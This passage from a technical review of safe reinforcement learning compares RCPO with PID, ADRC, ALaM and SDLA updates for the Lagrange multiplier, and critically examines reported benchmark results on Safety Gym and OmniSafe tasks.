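The derivative term responds to rising cost before the cost exceeds the limit. Suppose the running total is zero, K_D = 0.05, and the cost rises from 10 to 20 between measurements. The derivative term contributes 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 and the proportional term −0.02 × 5 = −0.1, so λ is 0.4 although the policy is still feasible, whereas with the basic update it would be zero. Because ∂ ignores falls in cost, the derivative term never slows a return to safety. It is sensitive to noise, so Stooke and colleagues smoothed the cost estimates and measured the rise over 15 updates instead of one.

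Only their derivation of the proportional-integral rule was new, although they believed that nobody had used such a rule for a learned multiplier before. In the thesis, Achiam shows that adding the penalty (K_P/2)g² to the Lagrangian, a method Hestenes and Powell each published in 1969, gives exactly the same rule in continuous time. The derivative term is not part of the older method.

### Experiments with the new update

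Stooke and colleagues built the controller on top of PPO and compared it with the basic update, using the same network for both. The fullest test used Doggo in the more cluttered goal task, with a limit of 50. They tried values of K_I from 0.0001 to 1, each with K_P at 0, 0.25 and 1, and averaged four runs per setting.

With the basic update, raising K_I made the oscillations smaller and quicker until they disappeared. The convergence theory behind RCPO requires λ to change slowly, but the slow settings broke the limit most.

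Moving λ fast, however, lowered the return. To find out why, Stooke and colleagues looked at the individual values of λ/(1 + λ), the share of the training objective given to cost, while Doggo learned to press buttons. At K_I = 0.1, this share jumped between values close to 0 and close to 1, so the agent learned almost nothing about cost in some updates and almost nothing about reward in others. At K_I = 0.001 with a proportional term, the share stayed fairly steady, most of the oscillation was gone, and the return remained high.

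In the goal task, the proportional term suppressed most oscillations when K_I was above 0.0001, and returns stayed high when K_I was below 0.1, so designers have a wide range of workable settings. Stooke and colleagues measured violations over a whole run by adding up the amount by which each successive policy exceeded the limit, without subtracting anything for policies under it. By this measure, the proportional term reduced violations in all four environments they studied, at every K_I below about 0.1. Above that, the integral term changed so fast that it dominated.

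The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in the button task and made the cost approach the limit more gradually. In two further tests, the limit rose partway through training, from 10 to 35 for Point and from 50 to 100 for Car. The derivative term again slowed the rise in cost and reduced the overshoot, which would give a human supervisor more time to step in.

Stooke and colleagues call their results a new state of the art on Safety Gym. Their comparison between update rules is sound, but their comparison with the 2019 baselines is much weaker. Their network had a memory of earlier observations, which the 2019 networks lacked, and their limits for Doggo ran from 50 to 200, while Ray and colleagues had used 25. A limit of 200 allows the robot to be unsafe in a fifth of its steps, so some of the progress on Doggo may reflect the looser limits. The controller also has three settings,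 compared with one for the basic update, and Stooke and colleagues chose them by hand.

No update rule for λ can remove every violation. Ray and colleagues point out that an algorithm that neither stores past experience nor models its environment must keep having unsafe experiences to learn from them. PPO does neither, so adding a PID controller does not remove this need.

### What this meant for RCPO

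Unlike the Safety Gym paper, the PID paper discusses RCPO directly, but it includes no test of the method. Stooke and colleagues credit Tessler and colleagues with showing that, under certain assumptions, a Lagrangian actor-critic converges to the optimal policy that satisfies the constraint. This overstates the result, since the RCPO theorem guarantees only convergence to a feasible fixed point.

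Their criticism is better founded. They argue that because the proof requires the multiplier to update slowly, the agent may run many policies that violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect.

They also reject RCPO's single critic because λ may change rapidly. In the three-update example, the proportional term took λ from 0.45 to 0.05. Suppose the expected return from some state is 50 and the expected cost is 20. The correct penalized value then moves from 50 − 0.45 × 20 = 41 to 50 − 0.05 × 20 = 49. Separate critics for reward and cost give 49 immediately, while a single critic still gives 41 until it learns from new experience, by which time λ may have moved again. The argument is convincing, but no experiment in the paper compares one critic with two. The argument also implies that a designer can't expect the same benefit from adding a PID controller to RCPO without separating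 the critics.

Their implementation does resemble RCPO in training the policy on a different measure of cost from the one it constrains. The critics discount future costs with γ = 0.99, while the controller responds to the undiscounted cost of whole episodes.

The last set of experiments is relevant to the claim that RCPO is "reward agnostic". Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the best feasible policy unchanged, but makes the λ needed to enforce the limit 10 times larger. Suppose the right value is 2 and the cost stays 10 above the limit until λ reaches it. With K_I = 0.01, λ rises by 0.1 per update and reaches 2 after 20 updates. With the larger rewards, λ has to reach 20, which takes 200 updates, and the agent breaks the limit throughout.

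Stooke and colleagues confirmed the effect by training the Point robot to reach goals with a cost limit of 25 and rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10. With the same controller settings, cost and return changed very differently during training at the three scales, and with the largest rewards λ had still not reached its final value when training ended. They then rescaled the cost gradient at each update to the same length as the reward gradient, so that a given λ always produced the same balance between the two. With this rescaling, the three learning curves were nearly identical.

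They ran this test on their own method, but the reasoning applies to any multiplier that starts from a fixed value and moves at a fixed rate. The final result of RCPO can be reward agnostic if training runs for long enough, but the time this takes and the number of violations along the way depend on the scale of the reward. The decreasing learning rate that Tessler and colleagues used for λ in their robot experiments would make the problem worse, because a multiplier that started far from its final value would slow down before reaching it.

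## Reuse of RCPO and new multiplier updates, 2020–2026

Learned multipliers became the standard tool of safe reinforcement learning after 2020, but RCPO itself has been used much less. Researchers who want a Lagrangian baseline usually run PPO-Lagrangian or a close variant. A few have run a method they call RCPO, with middling results. In 2026, three groups published new ways of setting the multiplier λ to stop it from oscillating, but only one group tested RCPO.

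### Lagrangian methods with and without RCPO

According to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), Lagrangian methods such as PPO-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian dominate safe reinforcement learning among algorithms that don't model their environment. SAC-Lagrangian adds a multiplier to soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from stored experience. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark with a wider range of robots, ranked Lagrangian methods first for safety and CPO-derived methods second. The CPO-derived methods kept reward close to that of unconstrained training by sacrificing safety, especially on high-dimensional tasks. Like the Safety Gym result, these results support learning λ in general, not RCPO's guiding penalty.

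The three new methods of 2026 draw on RCPO to different degrees. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) starts from Lagrangian methods and leaves RCPO out of its main reference list. Jiaming Zhang, Yujie Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, describe RCPO as background but don't run it. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Mingxu Zhang, Huicheng Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs both RCPO and a version of it with the paper's own multiplier update. A count of RCPO's citations would therefore overstate how many people use it and miss the many who use closely related methods.

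Mankowitz, who co-wrote RCPO, returned to constrained problems as a co-author of *A Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Framework* (2022). Mingxu Zhang and colleagues class that work with variational inference methods, and RCPO with methods that adjust λ by gradient steps.

### A reproduction on HalfCheetah

*Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 post in the ICLR blog track, reproduced one of the original robot experiments. It added RCPO to a widely used implementation of PPO and trained HalfCheetah for one million steps with the same torque limit. The robot walked forward within the limit, and the team called the results comparable to those of Tessler and colleagues, whose HalfCheetah had finished slightly over the limit.

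To get this result, the team raised λ's learning rate above the policy's, which the theorem doesn't allow. λ had to grow faster because penalties had a much weaker effect in the new code. A fixed weight of 1.0 left average torque at 39% with a reward of about 1,500, whereas in the original paper a weight of 0.1 had already cut torque to 13.9% and reward to roughly zero. The team also used one learning rate for the actor and critic, which removed the remaining timescale separation. They suggest that the penalties were weak because PPO limits how far the policy moves in one update, but Tessler and colleagues also used PPO, so this can't fully explain the difference.

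The result is consistent with the theorem, whose conditions are sufficient for convergence but not necessary. It suggests, however, that λ may change too slowly to be useful within a million steps if those conditions are followed. One robot is weak evidence for this, although Stooke and colleagues had already found that runs with the slowest multipliers exceeded the limit most.

The formula changes λ in proportion to the measured torque minus the limit, but the printed code subtracts a variable named after λ instead of the limit. Taken literally, this code would pull λ towards the average torque, which is a fraction below 1. A fixed weight of 1.0 left torque far above 25%, so the code could hardly have produced the reported result. The variable may just have a misleading name, since the program stores the multiplier it updates in a different object.

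### RCPO in OmniSafe and other benchmarks

The fullest set of scores for RCPO comes from OmniSafe, a software library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* gives results after 10 million training steps on 14 tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a later benchmark related to Safety Gym, with a cost limit of 25. In six tasks, a robot has to run without breaking a speed limit. In the other eight, the Point or Car robot navigates among hazards to reach goals or press buttons. The table below shows the number of tasks in which each method's average final cost met the limit, along with each method's average cost and reward over the eight navigation tasks.

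| Method | Speed tasks within limit | Navigation tasks within limit | Navigation cost | Navigation reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCPO | 6 of 6 | 2 of 8 | 33.4 | 5.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 5 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 32.6 | 4.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 5 of 6 | 2 of 8 | 28.7 | 8.0 |
| CPO | 6 of 6 | 0 of 8 | 40.1 | 7.8 |
| PPO with PID | 6 of 6 | 2 of 8 | 30.2 | 2.2 |
| TRPO with PID | 6 of 6 | 4 of 8 | 24.0 | 6.5 |

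RCPO ranks in the middle of the group. It met the limit on every speed task but never earned the highest reward on any of them, and on the navigation tasks TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower average cost and a higher average reward than RCPO. The counts could easily change because costs vary a lot between runs. For example, RCPO's cost with Car in the easier goal task was 23.1, with a standard deviation of 12.6.

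These scores also may not measure much of the 2018 method. OmniSafe lists RCPO as a second-order algorithm, alongside TRPO and CPO, which use the curvature of the KL divergence to choose each step. "Reward Constrained Policy Optimization" used A2C and PPO, which don't. OmniSafe's benchmark script groups RCPO with PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian under the label "naive_lagrange_policy". As in Safety Gym, the constraint is a plain sum of costs, so the benchmark doesn't test what was new in RCPO.

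RCPO also appears as a baseline in *Constrained Policy Optimization for Provably Fair Order Matching* (2026), which adapts CPO to financial markets as CPO-FOAM and also tests it on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks. On all three tasks, RCPO's costs were about 15% lower than PPO-Lagrangian's, and its rewards were 7% to 10% lower. Ordinary CPO had lower costs than either, the reverse of the Safety Gym ranking, and CPO-FOAM outperformed all three methods by a wide margin.

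I would give these numbers little weight if they stood alone, and they look worse beside OmniSafe's.

On the Ant speed task, RCPO scored a reward of 32.8 at a cost of 72.5, while OmniSafe reports a reward of 3,139.5 at a cost of 12.3. Different reward scaling could explain the gap in reward but not the gap in cost.

### Doubts about the PID update

The PID controller of Stooke and colleagues was the best-known fix for oscillation, but later tests disagree on how well it works. *Saute RL* (2022) reported no significant difference between PID-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian "even after significant tuning efforts". With the Car robot, the PID version had a lower average cost, 13.7 against 16.7, but the worst 1% of its episodes had costs of at least 83, against 64. Jiaming Zhang and colleagues write that PID often fails to beat the basic update, citing *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods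 in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 workshop paper by Spoor and colleagues. In OmniSafe's scores, PID lowered TRPO's navigation costs but also reduced its reward somewhat, while it halved PPO's reward and lowered its cost only slightly.

Tuning may partly explain this. The Car test in *Saute RL* used a proportional gain of 0.1, whereas Stooke and colleagues had tried 0.25 and 1. But if a controller works only with the right gains, the designer must still search for them, and tuning three gains is harder than tuning one penalty weight.

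*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still warns readers not to mistake a Lagrangian method for a hard safety filter.

### ADRC: a controller with a moving target

Mingxu Zhang and colleagues used active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), an engineering method that estimates and cancels everything pushing a system off course. They made two changes to the PID rule.

The first replaces the fixed limit d with a target r that starts at the current cost and moves smoothly to d. For example, if the cost starts at 65 and is steady, the limit is 25, and the speed setting is 0.1, the target is 54.4 after 10 units of time, 41.2 after 20 and 26.6 after 50. This keeps the controller from reacting to the whole excess at once, which would raise λ sharply and cause an overshoot. If a robot starts below the limit, perhaps because it can't yet run, the target starts there too, so early training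 is stricter than the constraint requires.

The second change is an observer, a running estimate of how the cost would move if λ had no effect. Write e for the gap J_C − r. Once the estimate is substituted into the controller, the update becomes

λ = (k_p + ωk_d)e + ωk_p∫e + (k_d + ω)ė − r̈,

clipped at zero, where dots again mean rates of change. The first three terms are the proportional, integral and derivative terms of a PID controller. The observer therefore amounts to a way of tying the three gains together through one number, ω, which the algorithm sets during training from the recent behaviour of the cost.

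The main experiments covered 12 tasks and four training algorithms, with a cost limit of 25. When PPO trained the Car robot to press buttons, 89.8% of training episodes exceeded the limit with the basic update, 85.1% with PID and 50.2% with ADRC. ADRC's improvement was large, but its average cost of 34.2 was still above the limit. On a goal task with a faster car, removing the moving target raised the violation rate from 33.1% to 65.4%, and removing the observer's gain raised it to 54.1%, so both seem to matter.

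Some of the paper's tables contradict each other. For three of the four algorithms, the main text's figures for a box-pushing task appear in the appendix under a goal task, and for two of them the basic and PID results are swapped. ADRC has the lowest violation rate under either labelling, but the comparison between PID and the basic update is hard to trust.

The paper also has the only direct test of a new multiplier update inside RCPO, with three seeds on each of two speed tasks. The experiments use OmniSafe, so the RCPO tested is presumably that library's version.

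| Task and method | Training episodes over limit | Final cost | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, RCPO | 18.3% | 15.0 | 2,296.8 |
| HalfCheetah, RCPO with ADRC | 0.0% | 10.2 | 1,642.2 |
| Hopper, RCPO | 37.6% | 37.5 | 1,554.6 |
| Hopper, RCPO with ADRC | 2.6% | 9.3 | 1,248.9 |

Adding ADRC to RCPO reduced the final reward by 29% on HalfCheetah and 20% on Hopper, so the claim by Mingxu Zhang and colleagues that the added safety doesn't reduce learning quality does not hold for RCPO. The loss is easier to justify on Hopper, where RCPO without ADRC finished well over the limit, than on HalfCheetah, where it already ended within the limit. In both tasks, RCPO with ADRC stayed far below a cost of 25, which suggests that it was too conservative. ADRC did better with TRPO, reaching a final reward of 2,394.1 on HalfCheetah with violations in only 1.2% of training episodes.

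### A separate multiplier for each state

RCPO and the methods above use one λ for the whole task. A policy can satisfy the limit on average while being seriously unsafe in a few states, and raising λ makes it more conservative everywhere. Jiaming Zhang and colleagues instead train a neural network that outputs a multiplier λ(s) for each state s. Earlier researchers had tried this and found that λ(s) oscillated even more than a single λ, because changing the network's output for one state also changes its outputs for similar states.

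The new method, ALaM, deals with this in two steps. Let F(s) be the expected discounted number of unsafe steps after state s, which should be zero. ALaM adds a quadratic penalty, (ρ/2)F(s)², to the usual penalty, λ(s)F(s). If λ(s) = 0.3, ρ = 2 and F(s) = 0.2, the effective weight on cost is λ(s) + ρF(s) = 0.7, so the penalty is stronger even before the multiplier changes. The quadratic penalty is an old technique from Hestenes and Powell, and it plays the same role here as the proportional term that Stooke and colleagues added to a single multiplier.

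ALaM then uses the same number, 0.7, as a target for λ(s). It computes these targets for a batch of states and fits the network to them in several small steps of ordinary regression. The older approach adjusted the network's parameters directly in proportion to each violation, and the size of the resulting change in λ(s) depended on the network's internal structure.

Jiaming Zhang and colleagues combined ALaM with SAC and tested it on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds each. They relaxed the requirement on F from 0 to 0.1 to avoid excessive caution. ALaM had the best overall combination of reward and cost, and its learning curves were steadier than those of SAC-Lagrangian and the earlier multiplier network. A version without the regression step oscillated more. PID also reduced the oscillations but often lowered reward. Their proof shows convergence to an optimal policy, a stronger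 result than RCPO's, but it assumes that reward is concave and cost convex in the policy and that the networks can represent the required functions exactly, conditions that neural network policies don't generally meet.

### Solving for λ at every update

For a fixed policy, the λ that minimizes the Lagrangian jumps from zero to the largest permitted value as the cost crosses the limit. Yu and colleagues designed structural dual adaptation (SDLA) to remove this jump. SDLA changes this minimization problem so that its exact solution varies smoothly. It solves the changed problem again for each batch of episodes and needs no learning rate for λ.

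The solution satisfies

λ = β(c + m(λ) − d),

clipped between zero and a maximum. Here c is the average cost, β sets the strength of the response, and m(λ) is a second average that gives more weight to episodes with a high penalized return. If every episode has the same cost, m equals c and the rule becomes λ = β(2c − d). With d = 25 and the default β = 0.1, λ is zero up to a cost of 12.5, then rises to 1.5 at a cost of 20 and 2.5 at the limit. The penalty thus begins well before the policy breaks the constraint.

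The drawback is that λ doesn't accumulate past violations. In this simplified case, a task that needs a multiplier of 4 to hold the cost at 25 would settle above the limit, since the rule gives only 2.5 at that cost. The basic update would keep raising λ until the cost came down. The paper's optimality theorem requires β to equal the ideal multiplier divided by the weighted cost at the optimum, and a designer doesn't know either in advance. Choosing β therefore brings back some of the hand-tuning that RCPO was meant to remove. In practice the exact value may matter little, since every value tried on the Ant speed task, from 0.1 to infinity, gave a feasible final policy with similar reward.

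PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the cost limit in 38.7% of training updates on Ant and 41.7% on Walker2d. SDLA reduced these shares to 6.7% and 13.0%, and its λ changed about ten times as much between updates. A faster multiplier was again the fix for late reactions, although RCPO's proof requires a slow one. A version that used a fixed threshold of d/2 in place of the measured cost still exceeded the limit in 24.8% of updates on Ant, which indicates that the early start explains only part of the gain. Yu and colleagues also tested SDLA on HASARD, a set of tasks in which the agent sees camera images, and it was the only method to meet the average cost limit in all 18 settings.

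They didn't run RCPO, but many of their baseline scores on the speed tasks are identical to OmniSafe's, so RCPO's scores in OmniSafe's table allow a rough comparison. Both methods met the cost limit on all five shared tasks, and SDLA earned more reward on each. Its lead was 2% to 3% on Ant and Walker2d, 18% on Hopper, 24% on HalfCheetah and 89% on Swimmer, where its results varied widely between seeds. RCPO finished with the lower cost on four of the five tasks, including an average of 3.0 on Walker2d against a limit of 25.
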